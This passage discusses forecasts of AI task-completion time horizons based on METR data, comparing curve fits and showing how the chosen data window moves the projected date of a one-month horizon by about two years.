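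His straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), or about 131 days, which matches METR's estimate since 2023. But it reaches a one-month horizon 11 months later than an ordinary least-squares line fitted to data since 2023. Because the two lines have the same slope, the difference must come from the level of the horizons or from the number of hours counted as a month.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the original analysis left out METR's data from 2019 to 2022, and that some of the curves probably wouldn't fit those years. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still scored within about three points of each other, but the older data produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

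Moss considered the shorter series acceptable and probably preferable for forecasting, partly because of that kink. He didn't fit two joined lines because the programs take a long time to run, so his comparison leaves out the shape that fits the stitched series best. The four curves he compared may score equally well because they all miss the same feature.

Some readers have taken the TH1.1 update as confirmation that growth sped up in 2024. Moss's result doesn't contradict them, because his main analysis contains no models from before 2023 and so provides little evidence about a change from the earlier rate. It does count against projecting continued acceleration, because a constant doubling time explains the recent data about as well as a shrinking one.

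### What the window does to forecasts

In METR's forecast, Kwa and colleagues extend the trend since 2019 and get a one-month horizon in mid-2029. If growth instead follows the 2024 to 2025 trend, they put half the probability in 2027 "and even late 2026". Changing the window therefore moves the date by about two years, which is about the full width of the long-run interval.

The stitched series up to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a similar spread. The ranges in the next table come from taking the standard interval for each slope and rotating the fitted line around the centre of its data.

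| Window | Date of a one-month horizon | Range from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | April 2029 | July 2028 to June 2030 |
| Since 2023 | October 2027 | February 2027 to November 2028 |
| Since 2024 | January 2027 | October 2026 to June 2027 |

The date range from the fit since 2024 ends more than a year before the range from the fit since 2019 begins, so someone who saw only one of these rows would be far too confident about the date.

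Including newer releases brings the forecasts closer together, mostly by moving the date from the longer window. Adding GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (at 16 hours) moves the date when the fit since 2019 reaches a one-month horizon seven months earlier, to September 2028. It moves the date for the fit since 2024 one month later, to February 2027. METR's current tasks couldn't confirm either date, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and a one-month horizon is ten times as long.
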